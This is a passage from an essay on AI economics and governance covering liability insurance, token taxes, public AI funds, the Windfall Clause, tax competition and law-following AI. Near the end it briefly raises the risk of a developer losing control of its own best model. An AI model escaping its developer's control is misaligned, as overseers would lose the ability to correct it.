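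Slow institutions delay safeguards as well as abuses. Amodei compares legislatures to a wise but slow tree in *The Lord of the Rings*, because AI can go from a toy to a strategic weapon in the years Congress takes to act. Whether slowness helps or harms citizens depends on whether the legislature passes limits before the army automates.

### Evidence that could settle the question

Both sides can explain almost any single event, since a new company's success and a rich donor's victory would each fit somewhere. Trends over several years would be more informative:

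| What to measure | If AI mostly helps outsiders | If AI mostly helps the powerful |
|---|---|---|
| Disputes between individuals and large organisations | Individuals win more often | Organisations win at least as often as before |
| New companies | They take a larger share of sales | They sell out or fail more often |
| Elections | Poorly funded challengers win more often | Spending predicts results better than before |
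| Contests between free and premium agents | Results become nearly equal | The premium agents' owners keep winning |
| Protests in heavily monitored places | They still win concessions | They become rarer while grievances remain |

Sharp and colleagues propose measuring, among other things, how many agents people use at each income level and how often stronger agents manipulate weaker ones. Researchers have hardly begun to collect this data. The most developed evidence is on protest in China, and it suggests that AI helps the government. Evidence from workplaces suggests that AI helps less skilled workers more. Studies of persuasion find that AI is highly persuasive in experiments but still has little effect outside them.

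The workplace studies mostly tested AI assistants that helped a person do the job. Sharp and colleagues doubt that beginners would still benefit if companies moved to agents that run whole processes on their own. Some studies already find that companies exposed to AI have hired fewer junior workers while keeping or adding senior ones. An assistant that makes beginners almost as good as experts gives them more bargaining power only if employers still need beginners. A useful study would follow companies as they replaced assistants with agents, and track the pay, numbers and promotion of the workers who had gained most from the assistants.

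## Measures that would change the incentives

Developers race because the winner keeps most of the gain and other people bear most of the harm. Laws, taxes and contracts can change how both are shared. They can also give more people a say over AI, or keep employers dependent on human workers for longer.

### Making developers pay for harm

In an earlier example, a developer did not buy a $100 million safety measure that would have cut the chance of a $51 billion failure from 2% to 1%, because most of the loss would have fallen on others. Full liability would make the measure worth $510 million to a developer rich enough to pay the damages.

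Compulsory insurance would also affect developers that could not pay damages themselves. A fair premium would be $1.02 billion a year without the measure and $510 million with it, so a developer that spent $100 million on the measure would still save $410 million. But either premium might bankrupt a start-up worth $5 billion, so compulsory insurance could leave only the largest companies in the market.

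CNAS recommends that legislators decide in advance who is liable, instead of leaving it to the courts, and that they help an insurance market develop. Insurers would have a reason to inspect developers, but they would struggle to set premiums because there is no record of AI catastrophes. They would also need enough money to pay claims. American nuclear operators buy as much private insurance as they can get, and after a serious accident they all contribute to a shared fund. Together these cover about $16 billion. A shared fund gives each company a reason to watch the others, but the public would still bear any damage above the limit.

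The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts use small accidents to charge AI developers for the risk of disasters too large for anyone to compensate. Suppose a certain kind of failure usually does little damage, but one in 10,000 becomes a $5 trillion catastrophe. A court could add $500 million in punitive damages to each ordinary case, so the developer would pay for the risk while it still had money. However, a judge or jury would have to estimate the one-in-10,000 chance, which would be difficult.

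Liability also gives developers a reason not to look for failures. A duty to monitor and disclose would remove that reason. CNAS wants developers to tell the public more and to report the most severe risks to the government, including those from models used only in-house.

Governments can also refuse to buy AI without good evidence that it is safe, but their purchases give them limited influence over the largest developers. The Pentagon's agreement with Anthropic was worth at most about 0.15% of the company's revenue at the third-quarter rate. The Pentagon used that agreement to demand fewer restrictions.

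A bill from Representative Pramila Jayapal includes a harsher penalty. According to Common Dreams' *Under Jayapal Bill, Every AI Company Would Need a Public Charter*, AI companies would need charters, as banks do, and could lose them for especially serious misconduct. The government would also approve each release and have a "kill switch". The threat of closure works even where damages are hard to prove, though officials would hesitate to close a company whose models run hospitals. The power to revoke charters would also be a strong weapon for a government that wanted to punish a critic, as a judge found the Trump administration had done with Anthropic.

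### Taxing AI

*34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026) reports that about three quarters of American federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labour. OpenAI and Anthropic pay no federal corporate income tax because they make losses. If AI replaces many workers before developers become profitable, the government could lose a lot of revenue just as more people need help.

Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose a tax on tokens, the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes. Developers already bill many customers by the token. With a 10% tax, a developer that charged $1 would owe the government 10 cents. The tax would go to the country where the customer is, and small developers would be exempt. To stop developers from under-reporting, the company that runs the computers would check the count in up to three stages:

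1. It compares the developer's figures with its own records, without looking inside the model.
2. If that fails, it charges for the average number of tokens that a model of that type uses.
3. If that fails too, auditors get access to the model itself.

Nobody has yet made the first two stages reliable, so for now the tax would need the third. A cloud company such as Google would also have a conflict of interest, because it would have to audit its own models. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own chips would escape the audit, and Irwin and colleagues suggest registering advanced chips to find such users.

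A larger gap in the proposal is that it taxes only final consumption. An insurer that replaced its clerks with AI would pay no tax on it, because the AI is a business input. This exemption avoids taxing the same product several times, but it doesn't remove the employer's incentive to replace people.

A bill in the House of Representatives would instead tax large AI companies 2% of the value of their tokens or 3% of their revenue from AI services, whichever is higher. These rates apply while unemployment is 5% or less and increase as it rises above that, according to *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026). The money would pay for jobs in areas such as construction and child care. At its third-quarter rate of sales, Anthropic would owe about $2 billion a year.

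This would replace little of the tax that workers pay. Suppose the government collects $15,000 a year in taxes on the job of the $60,000 employee. If an AI system takes over the job for $20,000, a tax of 3% of that raises $600. To collect $15,000, the rate would have to be 75%. Most of the gain goes to the employer's profits or to customers as lower prices, so a government that wants its share has to tax profits and spending too. It could also stop subsidising the industry. Ramzanali notes that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025.

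Growiec and colleagues expect token taxes to become less effective over time, as income shifts from software to the chips and robots it runs on. That prediction depends on taxing software separately from hardware. But the price of a token includes the cost of the chips, which is $12,000 of the $20,000 bill in the example. A tax on the whole bill would therefore also fall on some hardware income, and might stay effective for longer than they predict.

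### How much compensation would cost

Jackson and Kanik calculate how heavily a government would have to tax the winners to compensate the losers. In a simple version of their model, half of all workers can build AI and AI can replace the other half. With everyone starting on $60,000, their formulas give these results:

| AI productivity (1 = when firms first adopt AI) | Replaceable workers' wage | Builders' wage | Tax on builders that restores the others' $60,000 | Tax on builders that makes incomes equal |
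|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $60,000 | $60,000 | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | $30,000 | $120,000 | 25% | 38% |
| 9 | $20,000 | $180,000 | 22% | 44% |
| 16 | $15,000 | $240,000 | 19% | 47% |

Keeping replaceable workers at their old standard of living gets harder at first, then easier, because builders' incomes grow faster than those workers' losses. Sharing the gains equally requires ever higher taxes. A government therefore has to decide early whether it is promising to maintain workers' living standards or to share the gains equally.

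The tax rates would be higher in a real economy, where far fewer than half of workers can build AI. Jackson and Kanik point out that part of the gain also goes to the owners of scarce chips, energy and land, who could be taxed as well. They assume that nobody works less because of the tax, and their model has no other country to move to.

Taxing only a monopolist's profits would not at first raise enough to cover workers' losses. In one example, the profits cover those losses only once AI is about 5.9 times as productive as when firms first adopted it.

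### Public funds and the Windfall Clause

A government can also take shares instead of cash. Growiec and colleagues favour universal basic capital, under which every citizen owns a stake in the economy's machines and companies and cannot sell it. If sales were allowed, people who needed money would sell first, and ownership would become concentrated again. The stake grows as capital grows. A cash payment financed by a tax on capital can have the same effect on incomes, but only if it keeps pace with that growth, and the owners of capital would have a reason to lobby against the increases.

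Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed taking half the shares of every company with at least $200 million a year in AI revenue. TAG24's *Bernie Sanders calls for 50% public stake in AI giants* puts the resulting fund at an estimated $7 trillion, enough to pay every American over $1,000 a year from a 5% dividend. That implies companies worth $14 trillion, almost five times the combined value of Anthropic and OpenAI, so the estimate must include much larger technology companies or assume a great deal of growth. The dividend would cost $350 billion a year, which unprofitable companies could not pay out of profits.

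The fund would also move control to the state. The government would get voting shares and as many board seats as the other owners, according to PYMNTS's *Bernie Sanders Prepping Bill To Give the Public 50% Stakes*. Voters could influence decisions about AI through the government they elect, but a president who controlled half of every leading developer could pressure all of them at once. Non-voting shares would pay citizens the same money without this danger. Norway's fund limits its stake in any one company to 10%. TAG24 reports that the bill has almost no chance of passing, although the Trump administration has also considered taking stakes in AI companies.

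Developers could promise to share their profits even if no law required it. "The Windfall Clause" (Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, 2020) proposes that AI companies sign a contract to give away part of their profits if they earn more than any company ever has. In its illustration, a company pays nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% on profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% on profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% on anything above that. World output is now about $120 trillion, so a company that made a $2.4 trillion profit in a year would owe about $251 billion.

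Signing costs little today because such profits are unlikely for any one company. The promise would be hardest to enforce when it mattered, since a company that rich could move its profits to a sister company or pay for decades of litigation. OpenAI made a similar promise when it capped investors' returns, but it removed the cap before the cap had led to any payments.

### Tax competition

Suppose two countries each host data centres that earn $100 billion a year in profit, and tax that profit at 20%, so each collects $20 billion. If one cuts its rate to 15% and attracts half of the other's business, it collects $22.5 billion and the other $10 billion. When the other matches the cut, the business returns and each collects $15 billion.

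American states have already competed in this way. TechRadar's *‘They seem to have more money than God’* reports that Ohio expected its tax exemptions for data centres to cost $136 million in 2026, but they cost $1.6 billion, over 5% of the state's tax revenue. Virginia and Georgia each lost almost $2 billion. Ohio has since stopped taking applications for the exemptions. A government can therefore leave the competition, but it risks the next data centre going elsewhere.

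Taxing sales where the customer lives avoids much of this problem, because a developer cannot move its customers. A country can also tax land, which cannot be moved. But Irwin and colleagues warn that the United States and China could force smaller countries to drop a token tax. When European governments taxed digital services, which are sold mostly by American companies, the United States threatened them with tariffs. A group of countries with a large combined market, such as the European Union, could resist such pressure better than a single country.

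### Giving more people a say

Antitrust authorities can block mergers between developers, or stop a cloud company from favouring its own models over those of its customers. Jackson and Kanik find that every group of workers ends up better off with competition than with a monopoly if the government also compensates replaceable workers. But having more developers usually means more racing between them. CNAS therefore wants authorities to state how much concentration they will accept and when competitors may work together on safety.

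People who produce information could also bargain together. Suppose a developer would pay $100 million a year to use the work of 100 newspapers, but losing any single one would cost it only $200,000, because the others cover the same events. The newspapers would get at most $20 million in total if they negotiated separately, but together they could demand up to $100 million, as well as limits on how the developer uses their work. Vincent and colleagues propose that trusted organisations negotiate for journalists, researchers, artists and ordinary users. Governments would have to confirm that this does not break antitrust law.

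People have bargaining power only over information that developers still need. Developers have already trained on most public information, and their newer training methods depend less on it. A hospital with new clinical data is in a stronger position than a novelist whose books are already in the training data. High fees could also help the largest developers, because smaller ones could not afford them.

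Access to computing is harder to spread than access to models. In *The Intelligence Curse*, Drago and Laine (2025) hope that every home will one day have powerful chips, but they note that data centres run AI cheaply because they combine requests from many users. A government could rent data centre capacity for universities, charities and small firms. A programme costing $1 billion a year would equal about 2.5% of what Anthropic alone now spends on computing and infrastructure. It could support research and independent testing, but not a serious rival to Anthropic.

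### Models that refuse unlawful orders

If machines replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse an illegal order, developers could train the machines to refuse it too. O'Keefe and other researchers call this "law-following AI". The model would refuse illegal orders from anyone, including a president or the head of the company that built it. Customers will not reliably pay for this, since some want models that always obey, so a legislature would probably have to require it, at least for models governments use. Outsiders would also have to test the models and make sure nobody could secretly retrain them.

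The law is often unclear when somebody has to act. The California ruling against the ban on Anthropic came six months after President Trump's order, but an AI managing a ministry's contracts would have had to decide at once whether to comply. Refusing every doubtful order would obstruct elected governments, but obeying them all would serve any would-be dictator whose lawyer could invent a justification. A workable rule might be to refuse clear crimes, such as shooting peaceful protesters, and send doubtful cases to a court or an independent official, though no such rule helps once a ruler can change the law.

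### Keeping people needed

Drago and Laine would rather preserve people's leverage than compensate them for losing it. They want developers to favour AI that augments workers, such as tools a person directs, over agents that do the whole job. They would also make it easy for small firms to adapt models to their own knowledge, and ban AI systems from owning assets or sitting on company boards. Later, each person might live on the earnings of agents they own, which would be trained to act on their judgement.

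Employers will choose whichever method is cheaper. Suppose a $5,000 tool lets the $60,000 employee do the work of two people. The work of one person then costs $32,500. An AI that works alone costs $28,000, including $8,000 for checking. An employer that replaces people with AI therefore saves $4,500 per job and can undercut competitors that keep them. Drago and Laine themselves write that a company that keeps its junior staff out of kindness loses to one that dismisses them.

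A tax or subsidy of more than $4,500 per job would make the employee the more profitable choice again. If competition cut the AI's price to $12,000, the tax or subsidy would have to exceed $12,500. Preserving the need for workers therefore becomes more expensive as AI improves, except in work where AI still fails or customers insist on a person.

Drago and Laine accept that augmentation is not a permanent solution, but they want it to give people years to acquire property and strengthen democracy. In April 2025 they noted that, on the trend at the time, it would be almost seven years before AI could complete month-long software tasks 80% of the time. At the pace of late 2026, it will be about seven months before models can complete such tasks, though only 50% of the time. AI may take much longer to become capable of other kinds of work, but the period they hoped to extend looks shorter than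 it did then.

### Measures that work against each other

Some measures reduce both racing and the concentration of power. Others reduce one and increase the other.

| Measure | Effect on racing | Effect on concentration of power |
|---|---|---|
| Liability and insurance | Less, because haste costs more | Somewhat more, if small developers cannot afford the premiums |
| Taxing the winner's extra profit | Less, because the prize is smaller | Less private wealth, but more money for the state |
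| A public fund with voting shares | Less, if the government wants caution | Less for founders, more for the government |
| Blocking mergers | Usually more | Less |
| Merging developers | Usually less | More |
| Releasing weights | A smaller prize, but less time for a leader to pause | Less |
| A state project | Less at home, perhaps more between countries | Much more |
| Law-following models | Little effect | Less |
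| Favouring AI that augments workers | Less, if replacing people earns less | Less, while it lasts |

Some mistakes are harder to correct than others. Nobody can recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded, whereas a court can break up a merged company, though it may take years. If a government runs the only AGI project, reversing that would require it to give up its power voluntarily. Drago and Laine compare promises to do so with the Soviet Union, where a supposedly temporary concentration of power enabled Stalin's rule.

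They would avoid the conflict by making released models less dangerous. If laboratories screened every order for synthetic DNA, cities monitored sewage for new diseases and AI fixed software vulnerabilities, criminals could do less harm with an open model and governments would have less reason to restrict access to AI. This would work well against many kinds of misuse, but it would do less to stop a developer from losing control of its own best model, which is why they also want governments to fund alignment research on a large scale.

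### Acting while voters have leverage

Someone has to pass or enforce each of these measures. Workers can still strike, and politicians still need workers' taxes and votes. In TIME's *What Happens When AI Replaces Workers?*, Drago and Laine warn against relying on a government income that may never come. Irwin and colleagues likewise want governments to pass a token tax while they still have an incentive to.

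An early tax could slow useful development, and Irwin and colleagues would wait to collect it until AI profits become very large. Legislators can pass the tax now and have it take effect later. The House bill does this in part, because its rates rise with unemployment. But AI could hold down wages while unemployment stays low, and a rate that rose as labour's share of income fell would also respond to that.

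Developers can also agree to a tax more easily before anyone knows who will win. If three developers each have a one-in-three chance of winning a $1 trillion prize, a 30% tax on the prize costs each of them $100 billion on average. Once one has won, the tax costs that company $300 billion, and the company could spend almost that much on getting the tax repealed and still come out ahead.

The best reply to the worry about timing is that people can keep legal rights after they lose bargaining power. A retired Anthropic shareholder cannot strike, but she keeps her shares because courts protect property, and the founders rely on the same courts. If citizens owned ordinary shares, a government that cancelled them would also frighten every other investor.

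A right to payments from a public fund is more secure if the constitution protects the payments as well as the fund's capital. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982, and the state's constitution protects the fund's capital. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend roughly in half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut because the constitution did not protect the payment itself. People who had lost their jobs to AGI might have less power to resist such a cut than Alaskans, who still had jobs and votes.

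Even a constitutional right can fail if nobody with power enforces it. Since 1870, the US Constitution has forbidden states to deny the vote because of race. After Louisiana adopted a new constitution in 1898, the number of registered Black voters there fell from about 130,000 to fewer than 1,400 by 1904, and the federal government did not intervene. Congress passed an effective voting rights law only in 1965, after years of marches, lawsuits and boycotts. In the best-known boycott, Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, stayed off the city's buses for over a year. This hurt the bus company because most of its passengers had been Black.
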